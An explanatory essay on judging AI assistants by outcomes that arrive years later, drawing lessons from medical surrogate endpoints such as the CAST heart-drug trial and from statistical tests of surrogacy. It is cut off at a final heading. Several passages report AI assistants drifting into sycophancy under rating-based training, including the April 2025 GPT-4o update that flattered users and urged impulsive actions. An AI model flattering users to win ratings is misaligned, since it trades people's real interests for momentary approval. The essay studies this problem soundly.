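# Judging AI systems by outcomes that arrive years later

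## Why early ratings and late outcomes can disagree

Long-term evaluation of an AI system means judging it by how its users are doing months or years later. Developers rarely do this. They judge AI assistants such as ChatGPT mostly by ratings that users or paid raters give within minutes of reading an answer. Much of what people want from an assistant comes later. A pupil wants to pass next year's exam, and someone who asks whether to quit a job will find out only gradually whether the advice was good.

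The *true outcome* is the result people ultimately care about, such as survival, adult earnings or lasting skill. An *immediate rating* is a judgement that a user or evaluator gives during or just after the interaction. A *surrogate* is an early measure that an evaluator uses in place of the true outcome. For AI assistants, the usual surrogate is the immediate rating. Doctors and education researchers have worked with surrogates for far longer than AI developers, and most of the evidence about outcomes years later comes from their fields. Studies of AI users have mostly lasted days, weeks or months.

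### How ratings shape an assistant

A user can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or a rater can score it from 1 to 5. For training data, developers most often show a rater two answers to the same question and ask which is better, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). LMArena is a public website for such comparisons, where a visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes. In *$100M in eight months*, LMArena co-founder Angelopoulos counts more than 82 million votes on the site. According to LMArena, the votes have changed how companies train their models and which ones they release.

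Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such judgements to shape a model's behaviour. Lambert describes three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how well people would like an answer. Finally, the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. Whatever raters tend to like therefore becomes more common, including habits that nobody meant to encourage. Developers also train models to imitate good example answers and to solve problems that a computer can mark, such as mathematics. AI models now supply part of the feedback, but they too usually judge the answer as it stands.

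Developers can also train models directly on ordinary users' reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a reward model at Meta from the heart emoji that users of its chatbot attach to roughly one message in a thousand. They chose hearts partly because hearts correlated with "long-term satisfaction", which they measured by whether a user was still active between days 8 and 14. A share of hearts ten percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in that period. Two weeks is a short time, and users can return to a chatbot without being better off for it. In a live test, the version with the heaviest weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline, but its tone became noticeably bubblier and its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. With too much of this training, the model began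 ending replies with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!"

### Two tutors

An invented example makes the difficulty concrete. A company has built two AI tutors. Tutor A gives the full answer whenever a pupil asks for it, and Tutor B replies with questions and hints. Each follows a *policy*, meaning a consistent way of behaving. Pupils rate A at 4.6 out of 5 on average and B at 4.1. A year later they all sit a test without AI help, and A's pupils average 54 points out of 100 while B's average 60. (These figures are made up, but since 2024 researchers have run trials of real AI tutors.)

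The company has to choose a tutor long before the test. If it releases the one with the higher rating, it releases A. Collecting more ratings would not help, because they measure how much pupils liked the help rather than how much they will learn. A million ratings would measure the half-point gap more precisely and make the case for A look stronger. If the company also trains on the ratings, the reward model learns to score full answers highly, and training then makes Tutor B more likely to give them too.

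We can attribute the six-point gap on the test to the tutors only if the two groups of pupils were alike to begin with. If pupils had chosen their own tutor, the keener ones might have chosen B and would have scored higher anyway. A *randomised trial* addresses this by assigning tutors at random, so that the groups differ at the start only by chance. An intervention's *treatment effect* is the average difference it makes compared with not having it or, here, with having the other tutor.

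Studies of AI already face this problem. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) discusses a four-week study in which Fang and colleagues assigned people to different kinds of chatbot use and found no significant effects of the assignment. People who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse, but the researchers had not randomised the amount of use, so heavy use may have caused the worse outcomes or only been correlated with them.

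Because tests have different scales, researchers usually express effects in *standard deviations* (SD), which measure how widely scores spread around their average. Watts, Hart and Bailey (2025), in *How General is Educational Intervention Fadeout*, prefer to subtract the control group's mean from the treated group's mean and divide by the control group's SD. If scores on the invented test have an SD of 20 points, B's advantage over A is (60 − 54) / 20, or 0.30 SD.

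Long studies also lose participants before the follow-up, a problem called *attrition*. Suppose each tutor had 500 pupils, and 100 of A's weaker pupils, who would have averaged 30 points, leave before the test. The 400 who remain average (500 × 54 − 100 × 30) / 400 = 60 points. The results no longer show B's advantage, even though A's teaching was no more effective.

### Misjudging an answer, and rating it too soon

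A rating can be wrong because the rater misjudges evidence that is already available. Lambert lists several known biases that cause such errors. Raters tend to favour long answers and certain kinds of formatting, and the opening words can influence them too much. They also reward *sycophancy*, an AI system's habit of unwarranted agreement or flattery. Raters can also miss a false statement in a confident answer, even though they could find it with more time or a reference book. Expert raters, clearer instructions and fact-checking all help reduce these errors.

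None of that helps when the consequence has not happened yet. A pupil gives Tutor A five stars now but takes the test next year. An experienced teacher who read both sets of conversations might well predict that B's pupils would do better, but somebody would still have to check that forecast against the pupils' later scores. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, treat the immediate rating as a forecast too, one that the assistant's own words can distort. In their simulations, training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction while the users' real benefit fell.

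Some evaluators ask raters to consider long-term effects. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), raters ranked replies to people seeking advice by how much each would benefit the person in the long run, taking into account whether the person would stick to the advice. This question probably leads raters to consider things they would miss if quickly asked which reply is better, but their answers are still guesses.

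*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a small field study, found both problems. Eight people rated their everyday chatbot conversations immediately and again after about 44 hours on average. Trust changed in 40 of the 71 pairs of ratings, and fell in 32 of those 40. One participant had confidently emailed colleagues about a workplace policy based on ChatGPT's answer, then learned from one of them that the policy was no longer in force. Checking could have caught that error the same day. Another followed an AI-written recipe, needed YouTube to get through the confusing parts, and found the meal worse than expected, which they could learn only by cooking it. The study can show that ratings change after use, but with eight people, mostly doing homework, and a gap of about two days, it can't show how much they would change over a year.

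### Four paths an effect can take

The company could replace the stars with a short test on the day of the lesson. That would be an improvement, because a test at least measures learning, but it wouldn't show what happens to that learning afterwards. An effect on the same measure can persist, fade, grow or reverse over time, and a short evaluation is wrong in a different way in each case.

An early result is right if the effect persists, but the evaluator can't know at the time whether it will. Effects often persist. *Sustained improvements by behavioural parent training for children with attention‐deficit/hyperactivity disorder*, a pooled analysis of many studies, found that most effects held between the end of the training and the follow-up. In comparisons between treated and untreated groups, only 10% of effects faded and 3% emerged late.

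*Fade-out* is the shrinking of an early effect over time, and it makes short evaluations too optimistic. Watts and colleagues give the example of a programme that raises mathematics scores by 0.30 SD when it ends and by 0.10 SD a year later, so a third of the effect persists. They found fade-out for most interventions across 87 randomised trials in education. *Timing Matters* cites a broad analysis in which 45% of the initial effect remained after six to twelve months, and 18% after one to two years.

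An effect can fade without anyone forgetting what they learned, because the comparison group can catch up. In *The Nuffield Early Language Intervention (NELI) programme is associated with lasting improvements*, the effect of a children's language programme shrank from 0.33 to 0.22 SD. Both groups kept improving, but the children without the programme improved faster, possibly because their schools had learned of their difficulties and gave them extra help. Fading can also reverse the ranking of two programmes. Suppose one has an early effect of 0.30 SD and keeps a third of it after a year, while the other starts at 0.20 SD and keeps three quarters. The second programme then leads by 0.15 to 0.10 SD, so an evaluator who looked only at the early results would have picked the one with the smaller effect after a year.

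An effect that grows over time causes the opposite error. Early ratings understate it, so the evaluator may reject something good, such as a tool that takes practice to use well. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) warns that novelty can inflate early scores for a new AI tool, but it also describes a tool that users found more useful once they had learned to adapt its prompts. Harm can also grow over time, and a short evaluation will then understate it.

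The worst case for an evaluator is a *sign reversal*, an effect that is good in the short run and bad in the long run, or the reverse. YouTube once lowered the ranking of videos that it classed as "trashy". After three weeks people were watching 0.5% less, but after three months they were watching more than a comparison group. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports this case from a workshop of 26 experts, most of them from online platforms. Most of the experts thought reversals were rare, and suspected that they are overrepresented in the public literature because they make interesting reading. Their view is somewhat reassuring when the early and late figures measure the same thing, such as viewing time. It is much less reassuring when the early figure is a star rating and the late one is a test score, because those measure different things.

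Real effects do not always follow one of these paths. Hart, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Childhood Interventions and Life Course Development*, found that some programmes had small effects on adult life even though their effects on children's skills had faded within two years.

### Waiting or deciding now

An evaluator who wants the true outcome has to wait for it, and the model may no longer be in use by then. GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, received five major updates in about a year, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). A one-year study that began at its launch would have ended with results for a version that OpenAI had long since replaced. Waiting also keeps a good product from people who could have used it. Online platforms rarely wait that long. Sigerson and colleagues say a typical experiment lasts between three days and three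 months, and their experts all agreed that running one until the long-term results came in would be infeasible.

Deciding early has its own risks, as a GPT-4o update showed in April 2025. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and released it, then began withdrawing it four days after the rollout started because the model was flattering people, fuelling their anger and urging them into impulsive actions. The company thought a new training signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down data had probably contributed. That August, OpenAI promised in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) to better measure long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment".

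OpenAI could see that problem within days of ordinary use. Tutor A's problem would be harder to notice because its pupils are content and its ratings stay high, and the company may have replaced it twice by the time of the test. The practical alternative is to use a better surrogate than star ratings, perhaps an unaided test a week after the lesson, but that score can mislead as well. Medical statisticians have been working since 1989 on formal criteria for when an early measure can stand in for a late one.

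## Programmes and drugs that looked good and did harm, from 1978

The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, which enrolled boys from two cities next to Boston, had one of the longest follow-ups of any social programme. Richard Clarke Cabot, a Harvard physician, set it up to test his belief that a steady friendship with a responsible adult would keep poor boys out of crime. His staff rated 650 boys on 142 characteristics, including health, intelligence, aggressiveness and discipline at home, and paired boys who were similar. A coin toss decided which boy in each pair would get a counsellor. The programme started in June 1939. Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2022), in *Cohort Profile*, count the study as the first randomised experiment in criminology.

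Counsellors visited each boy about twice a month for five and a half years on average. They took the boys on trips, tutored them in reading and arithmetic, encouraged them to go to church and advised their parents. McCord's *Consideration of Some Effects of a Counseling Program* (1981) reports that more than 100 of the boys received medical or psychiatric attention and almost half went to summer camp. The control group got no special help. Wartime shortages forced the staff to cut the study to 253 pairs in 1942 and to end the counselling in 1945.

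Early checks found neither benefit nor clear harm. By 1948, 96 of the counselled boys had appeared in court, against 92 of the controls. By 1956, eleven years after the counselling ended, 107 counselled men and 95 controls had convictions for serious crimes, a difference that could easily be chance.

### Grateful clients who did worse

The criminologist Joan McCord had worked on the 1956 follow-up as a graduate student. In 1975 she began tracing the men again. She published her first results in 1978, when most of the men were in their forties, and by January 1979 her team had found 98% of them. Many remembered their counsellors fondly. McCord (1990) reported in *Crime in Moral and Social Contexts* that two thirds of those who answered her questions thought the programme had helped them. Her research assistant Richard Parente recalled in Freakonomics Radio's *When Helping Hurts* that some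 said they would have gone to prison without their counsellors.

The counselled men had done worse than the control group, though. They were significantly more likely to show symptoms of alcoholism or mental illness, to have high blood pressure or heart trouble, to work in less prestigious jobs and to have died before the age of 35. Among men with at least one conviction, the counselled men were more likely to have several. McCord later combined the worst results into a single measure: a conviction for a serious crime, death before 35, or a diagnosis of alcoholism, schizophrenia or manic depression. At least one of these applied to 42% of the counselled men and 32% of the controls, a difference of about 25 men in a group of 253.

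Thirty years of hindsight did not help the men judge the programme, because each knew how his life had gone with a counsellor but not how it would have gone without one. McCord concluded that neither the people who received the help nor those who gave it were good judges of its effects. A kind counsellor is easy to remember, but drinking or heart trouble at 45 has many possible causes, and hardly anyone would trace it to a friendly adult who took him swimming at eleven.

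The evidence of harm has since weakened somewhat. Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2019), in *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality*, searched death records up to 2017 and found no significant difference between the groups. By then 231 of the 253 counselled men and 215 of the 253 controls had died, at median ages of 69 and 70. But the researchers' best estimate was still a death rate 18% higher among the counselled men, with a plausible range from 2% lower to 41% higher, so the data fit no effect on lifespan about as well as they fit a moderate harm. The new search covered only deaths, so it doesn't change McCord's findings on drinking, illness and crime.

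The two groups may also have differed slightly from the start. The staff matched eight boys only after the programme had begun, and they put 40 brothers into whichever group the first brother had drawn. The criminologist Denise Gottfredson found small differences between the groups in the original figures, favouring the control boys on 19 of 20 variables, as Welsh and colleagues note in their profile of the study. This initial advantage could account for part of the ten-point gap.

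McCord first suspected that the counsellors had raised the boys' expectations without giving them the means to meet those expectations, which left them disillusioned as adults. She later came to blame the summer camps, where boys inclined to get into trouble had plenty of unsupervised time to encourage one another. Much of the harm appeared among the boys who had gone to camp, but the counsellors chose who went and may have picked boys who were already heading for trouble. McCord's son told Freakonomics Radio that boys who had counselling for longer turned out worse. Selection could also explain this pattern, since counsellors may have stayed longest with the boys who worried them most. Welsh (2025), in *The Longitudinal‐Experimental Design and the Development and Prevention of Criminal Offending*, still regards the influence of other boys as the explanation with support.

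### The heart drugs that passed their test

Cardiologists in the 1980s had a physical measurement, which might seem better evidence than a client's gratitude. After a heart attack, many patients have extra beats that start too early in the heart's lower chambers. Patients with frequent extra beats were more likely to die suddenly, and sudden death usually comes from a disturbance of the heart's rhythm. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, and a doctor could confirm this with a portable monitor within days. The drugs therefore seemed likely to save lives.

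The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved two heart drugs, flecainide and encainide, in the mid-1980s for patients with serious rhythm disturbances, because the drugs suppressed those disturbances. Doctors also prescribed them to patients with milder disturbances. Nobody had yet shown that the drugs helped patients live longer.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) was meant to show that suppressing extra heartbeats prevents deaths. The researchers first tried the drugs on each patient and kept only those whose extra beats disappeared or became much rarer, so the drugs had already worked on the surrogate for every patient in the main trial. They then randomly assigned 1,498 of these patients to encainide, flecainide or a matching placebo. In April 1989 the trial's safety board reviewed the results so far and was surprised to find 56 deaths among 730 patients on the drugs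 and 22 among 725 on placebo. The researchers stopped both drugs. In the final count, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) and 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%) had died after ten months on average (Journal Watch, 1991). The difference is one extra death for roughly every 21 patients treated.

The drugs had increased the kind of death they were supposed to prevent. Disturbed heart rhythm killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Fainting, heart failure and other problems that patients survived were about equally common in both groups, so a doctor who watched carefully for side effects would have seen little to worry about. The deaths wouldn't have stood out in one doctor's practice either, because people who have had a heart attack sometimes die suddenly anyway. As in Cambridge and Somerville, the harm became visible only when somebody compared outcomes with those of a similar group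 that didn't get the treatment. At the end of the trial the investigators still didn't know how the drugs had killed people.

### Four reasons why a surrogate fails

CAST became the standard warning about surrogates. The biostatisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets used it in *Surrogate end points in clinical trials* (1996), an influential attempt to explain why surrogates fail. An ideal surrogate would lie on the only path from the disease to the true outcome, and the treatment would affect that outcome only by changing the surrogate. The paper has four diagrams of what can go wrong. Fleming went through them again, with examples, in a talk summarised in the Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011).

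The surrogate may be a *bystander*, meaning that the disease affects both it and the true outcome but the surrogate doesn't cause the outcome. Pregnant women with HIV are more likely to infect their babies if they have few CD4 cells, a type of immune cell. But raising the count with a drug doesn't make infection less likely, because the count is a sign of how far the disease has advanced and doesn't affect whether the virus is passed on.

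In the next diagram, the disease causes harm through *several paths*, and the treatment blocks only the one that runs through the surrogate. The surrogate then improves more than the patient does. How much this matters depends on how much of the harm occurs through the other paths.

Relying on a surrogate can also lead to a *missed benefit*, when a treatment works in a way the surrogate doesn't measure. Fleming's example is gamma-interferon, a treatment for children with a rare immune disorder that makes them prone to serious infections. Researchers had considered a shorter study that would test whether the children's blood cells killed more bacteria in the laboratory. This would have spared half the children a year of placebo injections, but the researchers decided to count infections instead. The treatment cut serious infections by 70% but had no effect on the laboratory measure, so the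 shorter study would have led them to reject a drug that worked.

The last diagram shows a *separate harm* (or benefit), where the treatment affects the outcome through a mechanism unrelated to the disease. Fleming puts CAST here. The drugs suppressed the extra beats, but they also made fatal rhythms more likely through a separate mechanism.

Any of these could make an early measure of an AI tutor misleading. If pupils who ask many questions do well in exams because they find the subject interesting, a tutor that prompts everyone to ask more questions would raise the number of questions without changing exam results. Scores might improve on a quiz about this week's method, while the exam also requires pupils to choose between methods. Or the quiz could fail to detect that pupils are becoming more patient with hard problems. The tutor could also do harm if pupils learned from it but stopped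 doing homework by themselves, and lost more from that than they gained from the tutor.

Fleming's most instructive example is a trial of epoetin in patients with kidney failure, who are often short of red blood cells. The drug raises the hematocrit, the share of blood volume made up of red cells. Within each group of the trial, a hematocrit ten points higher was associated with a 30% lower risk of death. The high dose raised the hematocrit by nearly ten points more than the standard dose did, so deaths should have fallen by at least 25%, but they rose by 30%. The correlation came from comparing different patients within a group, and it may have arisen because sicker patients responded less to the drug. Fleming attributes the extra deaths to a separate harm, probably blood clots. Statisticians now use the term "surrogate paradox" for cases where a treatment improves a surrogate that is correlated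 with better outcomes but makes the outcome itself worse.

### Later cases

The diagrams are hard to apply because a trial measures only the net effect on the outcome, as Fleming pointed out, and a benefit can hide a separate harm. The causes in the table are therefore judgements, some much firmer than others.

| Treatment | Surrogate | What it promised | What happened | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
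| Encainide and flecainide | Fewer extra heartbeats | Fewer sudden deaths | More than twice the death rate | Separate harm |
| Rosiglitazone | Lower blood sugar | Fewer complications of diabetes | More heart failure; a suspected rise in heart attacks that later evidence did not confirm | Separate harm |
| Torcetrapib | Higher HDL cholesterol | Fewer heart attacks | More deaths and heart attacks | Separate harm; HDL may also be a bystander |
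| Oestrogen with progestin | Lower LDL cholesterol | Less heart disease after menopause | More heart disease in the main trial | Separate harm |
| Bevacizumab for breast cancer | Longer time before the tumour grows | Longer life | No gain in survival | Several paths, and side effects |
| Aducanumab | Less amyloid in the brain | Slower dementia | A small benefit in one trial, none in its twin | Several paths |

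A finding of harm can later be revised, as happened with rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug that reliably lowered blood sugar. In 2007 the cardiologist Steven Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski pooled its trials and estimated that it raised the odds of a heart attack by 43%. European regulators suspended it in 2010, and the FDA restricted it to patients who could not manage with other drugs. But a large trial designed to study heart disease had found no such increase, and independent experts who re-examined its records reached the same result. The FDA lifted most of its restrictions in 2013. The drug is still linked to heart failure, probably because it makes the body retain fluid. Lower blood sugar can also be a misleading sign of success. In the ACCORD trial, which Fleming also mentions, doctors used whatever drugs were needed to try to bring diabetic patients' blood sugar down to normal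 levels, and more of these patients died than of those given standard treatment.

Torcetrapib failed despite encouraging evidence from earlier cholesterol treatments. The first treatments lowered LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, by about 10%. Across 50 trials they reduced deaths from heart disease but not deaths overall. Statins lowered LDL by about 30%, and patients lived longer. Torcetrapib lowered LDL further and also raised HDL, the "good" cholesterol, by about 70%. Its makers tested it in some 15,000 people who were already taking a statin, and stopped the trial in December 2006. In the final count, 93 people on torcetrapib had died, against 59 on the statin alone. The drug raised blood pressure, which suggests that it did harm separately from its effect on cholesterol. But another company later tried a related drug that raised HDL with much less effect on blood pressure, and it prevented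 no heart attacks either, so HDL may play little part in causing or preventing heart disease. Fleming draws a more general lesson from torcetrapib in the talk, which is that a surrogate that worked for one class of drugs may not work for a drug with a different mechanism. Similarly, a quiz that predicted exam results well for human tutors may not do so for an AI tutor.

Early evidence favoured hormone therapy after menopause. It lowered LDL cholesterol, and women who chose to take it had less heart disease than women who didn't, though they also tended to be healthier and richer. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a trial of more than 16,000 women, reported 37 cases of coronary heart disease a year per 10,000 women on oestrogen and progestin, compared with 30 on placebo. The treatment encourages blood clots, which a cholesterol test doesn't detect. Here too, regulators have since softened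 their view. In November 2025 the FDA moved to take the most prominent warnings about heart disease off hormone products, citing the age of the women in the trial, who were 63 on average and older than most who start treatment.

Bevacizumab slows the growth of the blood vessels that feed tumours. In one large trial against advanced breast cancer, it increased the typical time before the disease worsened or the patient died (progression-free survival) from about six months to more than eleven. The FDA approved that use in 2008 on condition that Genentech, the manufacturer, run more trials. Those trials found a smaller delay and no gain in overall survival. Side effects included severe high blood pressure and bleeding. The FDA withdrew the breast cancer approval in 2011, but the drug is still used against other cancers. A delay in growth could matter to patients even if they live no longer,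 but the trials didn't show that they felt better either.

Amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease, is the most disputed surrogate on the list. Aducanumab clears much of it. Its maker, Biogen, halted two trials of the same design in 2019 because they seemed bound to fail. A fuller analysis then found slightly slower decline at the high dose in one trial and no benefit in the other. The FDA approved the drug in June 2021 based on the amyloid results, against the advice of its outside experts. Scans had shown swelling or small bleeds in the brains of about four in ten patients on the high dose. Biogen dropped the drug in 2024, before finishing the trial meant to settle whether it worked. Two later drugs that clear amyloid, lecanemab and donanemab, have slowed decline modestly in large trials. Clearing amyloid should not help if it plays no part in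 the disease, so these results make it more likely that amyloid is one of several paths to decline.

### Surrogates that have held up

Lists like this one contain failures because people write about failures. But blood pressure has been a good surrogate for decades. In 2016, Ettehad and colleagues pooled 123 trials and found that lowering systolic pressure by ten points cut major heart disease and strokes by about a fifth and deaths by 13%. Drugs with different mechanisms produced broadly similar benefits. Blood pressure is still an imperfect surrogate, since doxazosin also lowers it but led to more heart failure than an older, cheaper drug in a large trial.

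Viral load, the amount of HIV in the blood, has also worked well as a surrogate, but Fleming observed that "surrogates tend to work best where you need them the least". He considers viral load reliable if treatment keeps the virus undetectable for a year in patients whose immune systems are already badly weakened, but is more guarded about patients at an earlier stage, where a surrogate would save more time. Colon cancer is similar. In 18 trials of chemotherapy after surgery, treatments that delayed the cancer's return lengthened life in proportion, but the cancer returns so late, and so close to death, that using its return as the surrogate saves little waiting.

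Researchers still have good reasons to use surrogates. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, point to smaller trials, shorter follow-up and lower costs. When the surrogate is right, patients also get effective drugs sooner. Several HIV drugs reached people in the 1990s because regulators accepted changes in blood tests, and many of those patients would have died before a trial could measure survival. Regulators first approved the leukaemia drug imatinib in 2001 based on how patients' blood and bone marrow responded, and later follow-up showed that most of them survived for many years. A fair assessment of surrogates includes the deaths that waiting would have caused as well as the deaths from encainide.

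Across medicine, results on surrogates look better than results on true outcomes. In a 2013 *BMJ* paper, Ciani and colleagues compared 84 trials whose main outcome was a surrogate with 101 trials whose main outcome mattered directly to patients. On average, treatment cut the odds of a bad result by 49% in the surrogate trials and by 24% in the others. After adjusting for differences between the trials, the researchers estimated that the surrogate effects were 46% higher, with a plausible range from 5% higher to just over double. That wide range is a reason not to use 46% as a correction factor. The trials also tested different treatments, so part of the gap may reflect treatments that worked better. Even so, an evaluator who sees a large effect on a surrogate should expect a smaller one on the true outcome.

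### Approving first and confirming later

The FDA created *accelerated approval* in 1992, under pressure from the AIDS epidemic, as a compromise between waiting for the true outcome and trusting a surrogate. A company can sell a drug for a serious disease if the drug improves a surrogate that is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". The company must then run a confirmatory trial, usually one that measures the true outcome, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if the trial fails. Bevacizumab for breast cancer and aducanumab both came to market this way.

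The weak point of accelerated approval has been the confirmatory trial that is supposed to follow it. Once a drug is on sale, the company has less reason to hurry, and patients have less reason to join a trial in which they might get a placebo. In 2024, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff examined 46 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval more than five years earlier. Confirmatory trials had shown that patients lived longer or better for 20 of those uses. The FDA had nonetheless converted 29 of the 46 to regular approval, in some cases because the drug had improved another surrogate measure.

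Congress tightened the rules in December 2022. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants approval, companies must report progress every six months, and the agency can withdraw a drug through a faster procedure. In January 2025 the FDA proposed in draft guidance that, for a trial to count as under way, the company should generally have started enrolling patients and have a realistic date for finishing.

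Trial results are still arriving for drugs approved under the older rules. Sarepta sells two drugs for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease, that the FDA approved in 2019 and 2021 because they slightly raised levels of a missing muscle protein. In November 2025 the company announced the result of a confirmatory trial of both drugs, which timed how fast boys could climb four steps. The difference from placebo was too small to rule out chance. Sarepta blamed pandemic disruption for part of the shortfall and said it would talk to the FDA about full approval. By then, families had been using the first drug for almost six years.

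## Statistical tests for surrogates, 1989–2013

In April 1989, the biostatistician Ross Prentice published a formal definition of a sound surrogate in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice 1989). Other researchers were mostly satisfied with a measure that correlated well with the true outcome, but Prentice required that two treatments differ in their effect on the true outcome whenever they differ in their effect on the surrogate, and only then. He didn't require the surrogate to predict how large the difference would be, because a yes-or-no link is easier to check.

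### Prentice's criteria

Write T for the treatment, S for the surrogate and Y for the true outcome. The criteria are simplest when the outcome either happens (Y = 1) or doesn't (Y = 0), which is how Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, restated them:

P(Y = 1 | S, T) = P(Y = 1 | S)

P(Y = 1 | S) ≠ P(Y = 1)

The vertical bar means "given". According to the equation, once we know a person's surrogate, also knowing their treatment doesn't help us predict their outcome. Statisticians call this *unit-level surrogacy*, meaning that within one trial, the treatment affects a person's outcome only through the surrogate. The inequality requires the surrogate to help predict the outcome.

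In the earlier example of the two invented tutors, let a quiz be the surrogate and passing next year's exam be the outcome. Half of Tutor A's pupils pass the quiz, and 70% of Tutor B's do. With either tutor, 80% of those who pass the quiz later pass the exam, as do 30% of those who fail it. The exam pass rate is then 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% = 55% for A and 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 30% = 65% for B. The two calculations differ only in the share of pupils who pass the quiz, so if the tutors' quiz pass rates were equal, their exam pass rates would be too.

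Now suppose many of A's pupils pass the quiz by remembering answers the tutor gave them, and only 60% of A's pupils who pass the quiz also pass the exam. Pupils who pass the quiz no longer have the same chance of passing the exam under both tutors, so the criterion fails. The quiz still predicts the exam within each group, so a correlation wouldn't reveal the problem.

Prentice's example shows how hard it is to satisfy the equation. Researchers wanted to evaluate breast cancer screening without waiting for deaths, by counting diagnoses of "advanced" cancer. The definition of "advanced" would have to be broad enough that women without that diagnosis had almost no risk of dying of breast cancer. It would also have to be narrow enough that screening made no further difference to survival among women with the diagnosis. Broadening the definition to meet the first requirement makes the second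 harder to meet.

Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about finding many surrogates that would qualify. In the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, the treated group ended up with better blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking habits than the control group, but without the expected reduction in deaths from heart disease. He suggested that lowering risk factors may take years to bring its full benefit, and may never make up for the earlier damage. So a man whose blood pressure fell last year may have a different risk from a man whose pressure was always low, even if their readings now match.

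The equation is also hard to check in real data, because a researcher has to show that no effect remains once the surrogate is known. Small trials often miss real effects, so a surrogate can pass simply because the trial was too small. Molenberghs (2002) also notes that the criteria are equivalent to Prentice's definition only when the measures are yes-or-no.

### Why the "proportion explained" is unstable

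Freedman and his colleagues looked for a measure of how close a surrogate comes to the ideal. They estimated the treatment's total effect, then estimated it again among people with similar values of the surrogate, and calculated:

proportion explained = 1 − (remaining effect / total effect)

A perfect surrogate would leave no treatment effect after adjustment and score 1. One example was a trial of cholestyramine, a cholesterol-lowering drug, in 3,806 middle-aged men. Heart attacks or deaths from heart disease occurred in 8.8% of the men on placebo and 6.9% of those on the drug. On the logarithmic scale used in the analysis, the total effect was −0.261. After adjustment for the men's cholesterol one year into the trial, −0.131 remained, so cholesterol seemed to explain 50% of the benefit.

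The 95% confidence interval around that 50% ran from 7% to 591%. It was this wide because the 50% came from dividing by the total effect, which was only about twice its standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate). The data were consistent with any total effect from about −0.02 to −0.50. Dividing 0.13, the part that cholesterol explained, by numbers in that range gives anything from 26% to more than 500%.

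Freedman and colleagues concluded that the total effect should be at least four standard errors from zero. Even then, if the surrogate explained the whole effect, a trial at that threshold would have about a 92% chance of showing that it explained at least half, but only a 25% chance of showing that it explained at least three quarters. The cholestyramine trial would have needed roughly 13,000 men for an effect of the size it found to reach four standard errors.

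The other weakness, which more data would not fix, is that the measure divides by the drug's total effect, in which benefits and harms can offset each other. Suppose a drug prevents ten deaths by improving the surrogate and causes eight in some other way. The net benefit is two deaths prevented, so the surrogate "explains" 10/2, or 500%, of it. The figure can also be near 100% when the drug has a separate harm and a separate benefit that cancel out. Newer definitions, such as the one in *Assessing surrogate heterogeneity in real world data using meta-learners*, still divide by the total effect and so are undefined when it is zero.

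### From one trial to many

*Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments* (Buyse and Molenberghs, 1998) proposed a different ratio, the effect on the true outcome divided by the effect on the surrogate. If a tutor raises quiz scores by 10 points and exam scores by 5, the ratio is 0.5, and another tutor that raises quiz scores by 20 points should raise exam scores by 10. But one trial gives only one ratio, and the ratio may be different for the next tutor. In 2000, Buyse, Molenberghs and three colleagues therefore set out a method that uses many trials.

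The researcher plots each trial as a point on a graph, with its effect on the surrogate on one axis and its effect on the true outcome on the other, then draws the best-fitting line through the points. R-squared is the share of the variation in outcome effects that the line accounts for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). A high value indicates *trial-level surrogacy*, meaning that across many interventions the effect on the surrogate predicts the effect on the true outcome. An evaluator with early results for a new intervention needs this kind of evidence.

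A measure can be a good surrogate when we compare patients but a weak one when we compare trials. Cancer patients whose tumours shrink live longer than those whose tumours don't, so shrinkage looks like a good surrogate across patients. DeMets and colleagues describe an analysis of 24 trials of checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that help the immune system attack tumours. Across those trials, the correlation between the effect on shrinkage and the effect on survival was only 0.57, or an R-squared of about a third. For progression-free survival, the correlation was 0.42.

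Part of that weakness may be noise, since each trial only estimates its effects. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) gives an invented set of experiments on an AI product in which noise reduces a true R-squared of 0.6 to an observed 0.24. Subtracting the known noise from the observed variation removes most of the error if there are enough experiments, but with too few, R-squared remains very uncertain. In simulations for *Evaluation of surrogacy in the multi-trial setting based on information theory*, the true R-squared was 0.90, but five trials of 60 people typically gave a confidence interval from about 0.40 to 1.00. Making each trial five times larger raised the lower end only to 0.50.

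### How large a gain is large enough?

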